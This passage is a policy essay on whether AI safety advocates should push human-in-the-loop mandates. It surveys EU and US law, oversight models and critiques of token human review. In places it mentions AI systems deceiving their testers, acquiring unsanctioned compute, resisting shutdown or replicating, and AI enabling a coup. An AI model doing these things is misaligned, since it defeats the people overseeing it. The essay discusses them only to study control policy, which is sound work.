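# Should AI safety advocates campaign for human-in-the-loop mandates?

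## What a human-in-the-loop mandate requires

A human-in-the-loop mandate is a law or other binding rule that requires a person to make, approve or review a class of decisions that an AI system could otherwise make alone. Legislatures in Europe and the United States have passed such mandates for firing workers, medical insurance, public benefits and criminal justice, among other fields. AI safety advocates, meaning groups and people who seek public policy to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, must decide whether to campaign for more. These mandates are popular with voters and easy to explain. It is much less clear whether they would keep a powerful AI system under control, partly because laws with this label require quite different things.

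The question has become pressing with AI agents, which are systems, usually built on a language model, that carry out a task over many steps without instructions for each one. An agent can delete files, make payments or expose private data before anyone has read its output. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers commonly design agents to request the user's permission as they work, so the user is also the overseer. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of "loops", the written specifications that keep a coding agent running without step-by-step prompts, and finds that designers chose to require human approval in only 36 per cent of them, mostly where an action is destructive, involves money, or reaches a live system or the outside world.

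Lawmakers have begun to take that choice away. Khan's (2026) survey of American legislation, *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, describes a surge of human-in-the-loop provisions, written mostly sector by sector and supported by unions, professional associations and consumer groups. Some AI safety groups have moved from briefing officials to campaigning among the general public, and a requirement that a person decide is an obvious demand for such a campaign.

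### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and lawyers use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three traditions: aviation, where a person has to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where people supply the feedback a system learns from. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the human in the loop as anyone who takes part in one particular algorithmic decision, but warns that this definition is misleading, even though it matches how most regulators think. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses more precise terms for three separate positions: in, on and over the loop.

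Suppose a bank's model assesses a loan application and recommends refusal. With a person in the loop, the refusal has no effect until a loan officer approves it. With a person on the loop, the system sends the refusal itself, while an officer monitors its decisions and can halt or reverse any that look wrong. With a person over the loop, a manager sets the lending criteria beforehand and checks refusal rates, defaults and complaints every quarter, but nobody reviews this application.

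Each arrangement fails in its own way. Officers who must approve every decision start to rubber-stamp when the volume rises. Officers who monitor decisions on a screen become less vigilant. A manager who reviews quarterly figures learns of a wrong refusal long after the applicant has gone elsewhere. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend combining the three according to the stakes, for example by requiring individual approval for loans above a certain value and monitoring for those below it.

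Darapaneni and colleagues also give an example of how a reviewer's ability to catch bias depends on what the reviewer can see. An agent at a finance company proposes which accounts to freeze or send to collection, and a person reviews about 300 proposals a day, which leaves about a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour shift. The agent guesses from names which account holders are women and treats them more harshly. In a simulated log, it proposed adverse action 6 percentage points more often for accounts it took to be women's than for others at the same repayment risk. The simulation is not evidence about real lenders, because Darapaneni and colleagues planted the bias to see whether an audit would find it. But a reviewer who sees one account at a time would have little chance of noticing a pattern that an auditor with the whole log could find.

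### The gate and the switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role in decisions. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, which they call constitutive. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them, which they call a corrective role. This role includes periodic review and limits set in advance, so it covers most of what others call "over the loop". Baum and Laux argue that having a person in the loop does not always give the strongest protection of the three arrangements, although most people would expect it to because nothing happens without that person's consent.

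The difference between "refuse the loan once the officer agrees" and "refuse the loan unless the officer objects within an hour" is easy to miss. If the officer does nothing, the loan is refused after an hour under the second rule but not under the first.

Requiring a person's approval, however, doesn't guarantee that the person judges the decision. An officer who clicks "approve" on every refusal is a necessary cause of each one, and so meets the definition without having judged anything. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for a person whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system, and who is able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. That person need not touch every decision. Someone whose approval keeps the work moving is part of the process and may lack the distance to criticise it. They are also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept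 a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. So a bank with one trained monitor, who has time to study odd refusals and the power to suspend the model, may protect its applicants better than a bank with a clerk who signs everything.

Baum and Laux offer a conceptual argument with no measurements of their own. It establishes that requiring a signature is not enough, but not that monitors do better in practice. They concede that monitoring is hard to do well, because people who no longer take part in a process lose practice and attention. Their argument also does not remove one advantage of requiring approval. If the approver is absent or unsure, nothing happens, whereas a system that runs until a monitor stops it lets every error through when the monitor does not act. This matters little for a loan refusal, which a bank can reverse next week, but it could matter a great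 deal for an irreversible action.

Human approval is impractical for large volumes of AI decisions. According to an opinion piece in Singapore Law Watch, an employee might genuinely review ten AI decisions a day but clearly could not review ten thousand. Darapaneni and colleagues consider it impossible for people to approve every action of an agent that plans and acts over a long task, so they suggest requiring approval only for certain classes of action. Singapore's official framework for agents similarly recommends human approval at important checkpoints and limits on what the agent can do.

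### Two European models

European law contains both a rule about whether a person took part and a rule about what the person is able to do.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A bank could therefore get its customers' explicit consent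 to automated lending decisions and involve an officer only when someone complains.

The scope of Article 22 depends almost entirely on the word "solely". Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that processing is automated when it happens without human intervention. On a literal reading, then, a loan officer's signature takes a refusal outside the rule, however little thought went into it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in the *SCHUFA* case, about a German credit-scoring company, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Darapaneni and colleagues interpret the court as ruling this way because the lender adopted the score without adding anything.

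Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has a different structure. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it is first of all a duty on the companies that make them, who must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the amended text of July 2026, lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

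- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

Nothing in that list requires anyone to approve individual decisions. Article 14 requires such approval only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. The user may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

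An employer or a bank could satisfy the wording of Article 22 by having an inattentive clerk approve automated decisions. Article 14 is harder to satisfy that way, which is why Baum and Laux think it may protect people better. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object that Article 14 depends on almost superhuman overseers, who must monitor systems they may not fully understand, detect problems, interpret output and intervene. Article 14 is also largely untested, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

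### Four kinds of American bill

The United States has no general equivalent of either article, but it has many specific rules. By 2023, according to Crootof and colleagues, more than forty American government policies required some human oversight or involvement. The policies use terms such as "involvement", "review", "meaningful review" and "affirmative review", often without defining them. Khan sorts the recent bills into four types.

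| Type | What the person has to do or be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | Take some part in the decision | Virginia HB 1642 (law, 2025): no critical criminal justice decision by AI without human involvement |
| Worker in command | Reject, modify or override the output | Right to Override Act (federal bill, 2025): health workers could override clinical software on their professional judgement |
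| Greater weight for the worker's own evaluation | Investigate independently of the system | Washington SB 5956 (bill, 2026): no school discipline based on algorithmic predictions or scores without an independent human investigation |
| Functions reserved to people | Perform the task or make the decision | Texas SB 815 (law, 2025): no use of algorithms to deny health benefits |

The requirements in the table vary widely. Simple review can demand almost nothing. Some of the weaker bills only require a company to report whether a human reviewer took part. Others exempt a company from disclosing its use of AI once a person has reviewed the document, so a glance at the page is enough to qualify. At the other end, a reserved function removes the machine from the decision, so the term "human in the loop" no longer applies.

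The two middle types come closer to effective oversight, which needs a person with the information, time, skill and authority to notice errors and stop them. Worker-in-command bills give the reviewer authority. Bills like Washington's give the reviewer information, because they require forming a view of the case independently of the score. California's SB 947, on firing and discipline, began in the same group as Washington's, but the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* describes a narrower law than the one first proposed. Under California's separate privacy regulations, the reviewer must understand and evaluate the output, consider other relevant information and have authority to change the decision, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). Colorado's new law requires meaningful review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

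Legislators find it hardest to give workers enough time for review. An early version of California's SB 1011, a bill on critical infrastructure, would have stopped companies from setting performance targets that press workers to accept a model's recommendation. Khan describes the later version as giving workers "unimpeded authority" to override, but without that protection. Workers with only ninety seconds per case will rarely override the model, even if they have full authority to do so. Liability is also unsettled. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that the governor vetoed California's AB 2575, which would have shielded health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm.

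Legislators also do not specify what the person is for. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of those affected, being held accountable, and slowing a process that would otherwise run too fast. A reviewer who never catches a mistake may still give a refused applicant someone to argue with, and a union may value the job itself. People worried about catastrophe need a person who can detect a dangerous action and prevent it, so most of these benefits are irrelevant to their goal.

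### Rules on using AI and rules on building it

Almost all the laws described so far govern the use of AI, specifying who may fire a worker, deny a treatment or discipline a pupil with its help. New York's LOADinG Act, a typical example, bars state agencies from using automated decision systems without meaningful human review. Biometric Update's *New York governor signs legislation addressing AI, consumer data protection* explains that the act also requires an impact assessment at least every two years.

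A mandate on development would instead require a person's approval before an agent takes certain steps in AI research or training, such as starting a large training run, changing the tests that a new model must pass, or copying a model to other computers. Neither of the European articles requires this, since Article 22 concerns decisions about individuals and Article 14 concerns high-risk systems while they are in use. The newer American laws do cover the companies that build the most capable models, but they mainly require paperwork. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report safety incidents, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, and ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) mentions similar duties in California. A company could fully meet such duties while its agents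 ran experiments that no person had approved.

This gap matters because many of the worst outcomes that safety advocates fear would begin inside a developer. An AI system might deceive the people who test it, gain access to computing power that nobody meant it to have, or help to design its successors faster than anyone could check the work. All of this could happen before a bank or a hospital bought the product, and a law on loan refusals would not apply to it. The boundary between use and development is not always clear. An agent that writes code for an AI company is in use and is building AI at the same time, and a bill on critical infrastructure governs use where one wrong action could do enormous damage. Still, even ten more laws on firing and medical insurance would give advocates very little control over training.

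AI safety advocates include academic researchers, former employees of AI companies, and well-known organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI. They could also campaign for other measures. Governments could require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, or require outside audits of developers' safety claims (California has already created a registry of AI auditors). They could require companies to get a licence before starting the largest training runs, or pause the training of more powerful systems until developers had met agreed conditions. All of these measures can apply during development, and none relies on a person catching a bad action as it happens. They are compatible with human approval, which a regulator could make a condition of a licence. But advocates have limited money and legislators have limited patience, so a campaign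 for human-in-the-loop laws would leave less of both for the alternatives.

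## The case for campaigning for mandates

There are at least five arguments for campaigning for human-in-the-loop mandates. The first is that demanding human decision-makers could win AI safety advocates political allies they would not otherwise reach. The other four concern what the laws would do once in force, such as slow the handover of decisions to machines or preserve skills that a society might need later. None of the five depends mainly on reviewers catching the machine's mistakes, so evidence that reviewers miss many of them would not be enough to refute the case. But the arguments support different laws, so a campaigner convinced by all five would still have to decide which law to ask for.

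### Allies outside AI safety

Many voters have a view on whether software should be able to fire them or deny coverage for their surgery, but few have one on technical safety, the work of making an AI system behave as intended whether or not a person is checking it. Advocates who campaigned on these uses of software could join forces with unions, churches and parents' groups, which have far more members than any AI safety organisation and more experience getting bills passed. A coalition of left and right would also make it harder for either party to dismiss AI safety as the other's cause.

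The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has shown that such a coalition can form. In early January 2026, about 90 political and community leaders met in New Orleans at its invitation. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a Verge article reprinted by the Institute for Family Studies, reports that none of them knew who else was coming, and that church leaders and conservative academics found themselves sitting beside union representatives. The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. The institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), explains that participants wrote the text in several workshops and finalised it after the New Orleans meeting. The institute also wrote some of the text itself,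 and an interactive draft of the declaration labels the preamble "Draft Preamble by FLI".

More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed. They include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio; and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Hardin lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America among the supporting organisations. The Future of Life Institute is also spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, which began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) found that large majorities endorsed human control of AI, so it has reason to expect a receptive audience.

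The first part of the Declaration, "Keeping Humans in Charge", has seven clauses:

- Humanity must remain in control, and people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems".
- People should have the authority and capacity to understand, guide, forbid and override AI systems.
- Governments should prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it.
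- Powerful systems must have an off-switch that lets operators shut them down promptly.
- Developers must not design systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.
- Highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable need independent oversight, including a review before anyone develops them.
- Companies must describe their systems' capabilities and limits honestly.

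None of these clauses requires a person to approve individual decisions. An override power and an off-switch put a person on the loop rather than in it, and the first clause lets people delegate as much as they like. A company could let an agent work unattended all night and still comply with the off-switch clause, as long as its operators could stop it. For everyday decisions, this is a weaker requirement than the Texas law that bars insurers from using algorithms to deny benefits. But the clauses on superintelligence, dangerous designs and independent review apply to companies while they are building AI, unlike laws on insurance and firing.

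No major AI safety group appears to campaign for a general law requiring a person to approve AI decisions. PauseAI wants a halt to the training of more powerful models, and ControlAI wants a prohibition on superintelligence. The strongest supporters of laws requiring human approval are the unions and professional associations that Khan found behind the American bills, and they mostly seek these laws one sector at a time. The Declaration is therefore good evidence that a broad coalition will sign a statement about human control, but weaker evidence that the same coalition would campaign for a mandate.

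The coalition argument works only if the allies use their political influence to support laws that reduce the risk of catastrophe, and they may want something else. In a supplement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, supports the Declaration's spirit and its five headings. It adds that work is essential to human dignity and lists eight policies of its own, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and worker training. None of the eight mentions superintelligence or loss of control. The closest is a proposal to give workers a voice in AI research and development, which could affect work inside an AI developer, but workers would probably use it to protect jobs.

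This difference would matter once negotiations began. Suppose a state legislature offered the unions a strong bill on automated firing in return for dropping a clause on AI training. The unions would have good reason to accept, since their members' concern is firing, and the safety advocates would have spent their money on a law that does little for their own cause. They might still gain allies for a later attempt, although a small law may not lead to a larger one. Bannon and Rice can both sign a sentence about human control because it doesn't settle, as a bill must, which decisions need a person, who that person is and who pays for them.

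### Slowing the handover

Some supporters want mandates because human review is slow and expensive, which is also why businesses object to them. If a person must review each decision, an organisation can delegate decisions to AI only as fast as it can hire and train reviewers. This gives researchers time to find out how to make the systems safe.

If a mandate required a person to review every claim, and each review took five minutes, an insurer that receives 10,000 claims a day would need about 104 reviewers working eight-hour days. A new model that assessed claims ten times faster would not change that number. The mandate would therefore limit how much the insurer gained from each improvement in the model, and so how quickly it handed more of its work to AI.

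A voluntary rule could not sustain human oversight for long. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that companies that keep strict human oversight will fall behind those that let AI systems take substantial control, perhaps so far behind that they can no longer compete. An insurer that had people review every claim while its rivals reviewed none would have to charge more and would lose customers. A law that binds every insurer in the market removes that disadvantage. This is the usual economic case for regulation, and one of the better reasons to seek a law rather than ask companies for promises.

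The delay depends on reviewers spending five minutes on each claim. If they glance at each one for five seconds, the same 10,000 claims take about 14 hours of work, which two people can do. The insurer would then have a human in the loop for every decision and almost no delay. Employers have a motive to shorten reviews because every minute they cut saves them money.

Kulveit and colleagues identify a harder problem, which is that the incentive to get around a restriction grows with the value it sacrifices. The more a mandate costs companies, the more it will slow them while it holds, but the more they also gain by lobbying against it or finding a way to comply only on paper. Advocates who want delay can't solve this by drafting the mandate more carefully, because the cost that companies want to avoid is what causes the delay.

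The delay also has to slow AI development, since that is the work safety researchers are trying to keep up with. Requiring reviewers at an insurer slows the use of AI in insurance, but the company that supplies the model can go on training its successor at full speed. Having fewer paying customers might leave that company with less money for training, but this is an indirect way to slow it. Delaying only the use of AI could even add risk. If models improved for five years while the law held back their use, and the law then lapsed, companies would hand over five years' worth of decisions at once to systems with little record in ordinary work. A mandate that required a person's approval for steps in AI development would fit the argument much better.

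### People who can refuse

Someone who orders a crime usually needs other people to carry it out, and they may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. It points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, and that this need for cooperation spreads power through society. If AI systems could do all those jobs and obeyed a single leader, the leader would no longer need that cooperation. The report considers the danger greatest in the armed forces, where autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might have refused to fire on their fellow citizens.

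In *Keep humans in the loop*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, McKernon and Shovelain apply a similar idea to society in general. They use "loop" to mean any system that people live and work in, such as a supply chain or a government, and argue that such systems treat people better when people with some empathy and influence work inside them. For example, workers object when something is likely to hurt someone, and soldiers have to be willing to fight. They dislike both remote-controlled and fully autonomous military drones, but would probably favour the remote-controlled kind because a person still has to take part.

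They also suggest a way to choose which jobs matter most. In a diagram of an organisation, with people as points and working relationships as lines, a clerk who enters data alone sits at the edge, with one line or none. Replacing the clerk with software removes little human contact. A caseworker who is the only link between benefit claimants and the officials who set the rules sits in the middle. Replacing the caseworker cuts the two groups off, so officials may never hear that a rule is causing hardship. On this view, a mandate should protect the caseworker before the clerk. Where software has already replaced the person in the middle, McKernon and Shovelain want the people on either side to have another way to reach each other, as shoppers can still call an assistant at a self-service checkout.

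This argument has an advantage over the usual case for human review, because refusing an obviously illegal order doesn't require technical knowledge. A soldier doesn't need to understand how a targeting system works to know that the people in front of it are unarmed protesters. The argument also addresses a danger that technical safety may not remove. An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants is safe in one sense, but it is very dangerous if the owner wants to overthrow the government.

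But most mandates require only one person for each decision, and the protection that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe comes from needing many people to agree. Suppose that each person whose agreement is required has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order, and that any refusal stops it. The order goes through 95 per cent of the time with one approver, but only about 8 per cent of the time with 50 who decide independently. Real people do not decide independently, and an army can often act without its most reluctant members, so the benefit of numbers would be smaller. Even so, if one officer controlling a thousand drones could satisfy a rule that a human must approve every strike, the rule would preserve very little of the restraint that an army of thousands provides.

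A leader can also choose the approver. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities arrested him, and the army went in under other officers. For a refusal to stop an order, a law would have to spread approval power among people the leader cannot easily dismiss, such as judges or members of an opposition party. It would also have to take effect long before any crisis, when the armed forces are deciding which weapons to buy, because a leader who is breaking the constitution is unlikely to respect a law on AI.

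Neither work calls for a general mandate. McKernon and Shovelain recommend caution about automating certain roles. They present their claim about empathy as a hypothesis, and give examples but don't test it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mainly recommend rules for AI systems and for access to them. They say developers should build models that refuse to help with a coup, check them for hidden loyalties, and make sure no small group has sole use of the most powerful ones. Advocates can use this account of the danger, but would have to make their own case that a mandate is the remedy.

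### Staying necessary

Refusal matters most in an emergency. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a slower danger that could arise without a coup or a rebellious AI. They argue that large institutions serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people to function. They think the second reason may matter more, though this dependence is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

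Kulveit and colleagues' first example is the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Companies make things that people want largely because people have money, and people have money largely because companies need their work. Governments similarly depend on their citizens, who pay taxes, staff the offices and serve in the army. States that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and can ignore them more easily, which Kulveit and colleagues take as a hint of what happens when this dependence weakens. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and did most of the government's work, every state could end up in that position.

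A mandate could preserve some of this dependence. An insurer that may not deny a claim without a doctor's decision has to keep employing doctors. They keep earning, they know what the company is doing, and if they all walk out, the company cannot deny anyone's claim. This holds even if the doctors are no more accurate than the software. Kulveit and colleagues include laws "mandating human oversight for critical decisions" among their suggested responses, along with limits on what AI systems may own and taxes on the revenue they generate.

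They don't expect much from these laws alone. Besides the incentive to evade, they warn that some countries may refuse to adopt the same rules. If some states give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies may end up in the states where people have the least influence. They also doubt that people can closely oversee AI labour that is so fast, large and complex. They conclude that measures limiting AI's influence "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps", although these may be important steps towards something more robust. That supports a mandate only as part of a longer plan.

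Their own account of institutions raises a further difficulty. A farmer's influence comes from the country's need for food, which no government can abolish by voting. The insurer's doctors are needed only because a law requires them. They have real bargaining power while the law stands, but the company stands to gain from repealing it, and to gain more as its software improves. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar problem with redistribution. If people lose their economic role and live on state payments, they depend more on the state while the state needs them less. Mandates would create a similar dependence, because people would keep their place in the economy only as long as legislators were willing to protect it.

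How serious this is depends partly on how fast AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, objects that the scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled for a decade, a stopgap mandate might last long enough for governments to devise something better. But people might also keep their roles for that decade without a mandate, because AI would not be good enough to replace them.

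Safety researchers recommended human oversight before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, but for a different reason. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside advised against letting AI systems make decisions fully autonomously. They argued that nobody could inspect the systems' inner workings well enough, and that the systems often gave reasonable results but were not highly reliable. A person involved in key decisions could double-check the irreversible ones. They also urged companies and governments to coordinate on this standard because they expected competition to erode it.

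The 2023 argument gets weaker as AI systems become more reliable, and at some point a person's check might add more errors than it removes. The argument from retained influence gets stronger as the systems become more capable, because institutions then have less need of people for other reasons. Advocates who rely on the 2023 argument should therefore be willing to drop the mandate once the systems are good enough. Those who rely on retained influence should want to keep it even then, and would have to tell voters that they were accepting slower or worse decisions to preserve human influence.

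### Keeping what would be hard to rebuild

An organisation can remove its human decision-makers in an afternoon but may need years to replace them, because it has to recruit and train new staff, and the people who knew how to do the work unaided may have retired. The argument for mandates is that, since nobody yet knows how far to trust advanced AI with important decisions, a society should give something up to keep the option of reversing course. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* expresses this concern in two clauses, which state that AI development must not irreversibly limit people's control over their future and that AI systems should strengthen their users instead of weakening them.

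Suppose a hospital could keep a team that reads scans without software for $2 million a year, and that rebuilding the team after disbanding it would cost $30 million. Keeping the team for five years would cost $10 million, which on these figures alone is worth paying if the chance of needing the team again is more than one in three. That threshold would be lower if patients would be harmed during the years when the hospital had neither trustworthy software nor trained staff, and higher if the software were so good that keeping people on the job led to more deaths.

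The loss can begin before the software is ready, because people stop learning to do a task once they expect machines to take it over. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. A medical student who thinks software will read all the scans in ten years has little reason to specialise in reading them, and a hospital that thinks so has little reason to pay for the training. The resulting shortage of specialists makes automation harder to avoid. A mandate could interrupt this by guaranteeing that the jobs will exist, provided students and hospitals believe the law will last.

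Legal powers are similarly easier to protect than to restore. Today most institutions still have people with the authority to reject what a machine recommends, and a legislature can protect that authority without forcing many companies to reorganise. In ten years, it might have to restore that authority against opposition from companies whose businesses depend on its absence and that have grown rich enough to lobby hard. This gives advocates a reason to act early, even while they are uncertain how dangerous AI will be.

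But a mandate can preserve a job without preserving the skill it requires. A specialist who has spent ten years approving the software's readings may no longer be able to read a difficult scan alone. Baum and Laux expect people who only monitor to lose practice, and approvers would too, since clicking "approve" is hardly better practice than watching. To maintain skills, a law would have to make people do some of the work themselves, for example by requiring them to form their own view before seeing the software's output, or to handle a share of cases without it. Washington's bill on school discipline comes close because it requires an independent human investigation, but simple review laws like Virginia's do not.

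Mandates can also be hard to undo. Once a profession's jobs depend on a mandate, its members will defend it whether or not it keeps anyone safe, and legislators may not want to return to the issue. Advocates who want to act early would therefore need strong wording in the first version and would have to defend it through every draft. California's SB 1011, for example, lost its limit on performance targets during drafting.

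## The case against campaigning for mandates

Critics of human-in-the-loop mandates argue that a person can be present at every decision without controlling any of them. They say that most reviewers cannot tell when a system is wrong, and that requiring reviewers by law makes it easier to adopt bad systems and to blame the wrong people when those systems fail. Even if the mandates did no harm, AI safety advocates might achieve more by spending the same money and effort elsewhere.

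### Green's two flaws

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement when the algorithm produces a particular result, such as a judge's decision whether to follow a score that favours releasing a defendant.

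Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". All of them rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms. According to Green, the first flaw is that most research contradicts this assumption.

Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions often change nothing, because officials in courts and child welfare agencies usually make the final decision already. Where such a restriction does apply, a token reviewer can satisfy it, as with Article 22 of the GDPR. Many of these laws also let people ask for human review afterwards, but the request has to come from someone the decision has already harmed, who may not know that the right exists.

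Officials who have discretion to override algorithms do use it, but they are bad at choosing when, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice.

The documents that call for "meaningful" input never define it precisely, but they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its output. Green doubts that any of these conditions helps much. Judges can already disagree, and their overrides often make outcomes worse. Explanations can lead people to trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to check the output.

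An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green thinks checking a prediction is harder than making one. He accepts that better design could help, for example by having officials record their own view before they see the algorithm's, but he doesn't expect it to solve the problem.

The second flaw follows from the first. If reviewers cannot correct a bad algorithm, requiring human review makes the algorithm look safe without making it safer. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. The score can improve sentencing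 only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it may never change one. If the court distrusted COMPAS, it should have demanded a better tool or kept COMPAS out of the courtroom.

Human oversight also lets agencies and vendors shift blame to the people overseeing a system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to buy and use the system were more responsible, and adds that shifting blame this way would be harmful even if reviewers were reliable.

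Green would make agencies justify each algorithm, and any human check on it, with evidence and public approval before they use it. He does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone, so the second flaw he identifies depends on what would happen without the mandate. A mandate does harm if it gives an agency an excuse to keep a bad algorithm it would otherwise drop, but a weak reviewer may be better than none if the agency would otherwise run the algorithm unchecked. AI development is closer to the latter case, since developers can already let agents run experiments without approval and don't need a reviewer to make this acceptable. A weak mandate could still do harm there if it took the place of a stricter law.

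### A presence without a power

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop" itself. In engineering, a control loop carries readings from a machine's sensors to a controller and sends instructions back, so a person inserted into it can change what the machine does. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means passing on information, normally without expecting them to act. Most systems that make decisions about people have no control loop. They take in information from many places and produce a decision, and nothing returns along the same path. The phrase therefore suggests to the public that a person can change what the system does, when that person may only be kept informed.

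Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system look good by mentioning a person whose effect nobody has shown. The law can encourage this. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that a human was involved and leave the details vague. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on the decision and what evidence there is of that effect.

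Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, apply a similar test to AI agents. They argue that overseers need to know what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, control its behaviour and intervene in time. Developers mostly provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, approval requests and undo options. But a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Adding more checks creates another problem, because an agent loses much of its value if its user has to review every action. Passi and Singh also expect very reliable agents to be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, since users become complacent when failures are rare.

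Mitchell and colleagues, like Baum and Laux, expect overseers to lose attention and skill. They also warn that poor oversight could affect how later systems behave, because developers commonly train models on human feedback.

The humanwashing argument is about language, and Wilson and colleagues do not measure how often companies humanwash. A well-drafted law could avoid the objection by specifying the reviewer's powers, training and time. A public campaign has less room for detail. Voters can remember "keep a human in charge", but few will notice if a committee deletes the clause that gives the human enough time. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, fears that policymakers will "confuse human presence with human judgment". The result would be oversight theater, a human role that satisfies a rule or reassures the public without changing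 what the system does.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes people who take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The name comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and the designers had built a control room that misled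 the operators. Prosecutors charged the safety driver after the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, which raises the same concern about AI.

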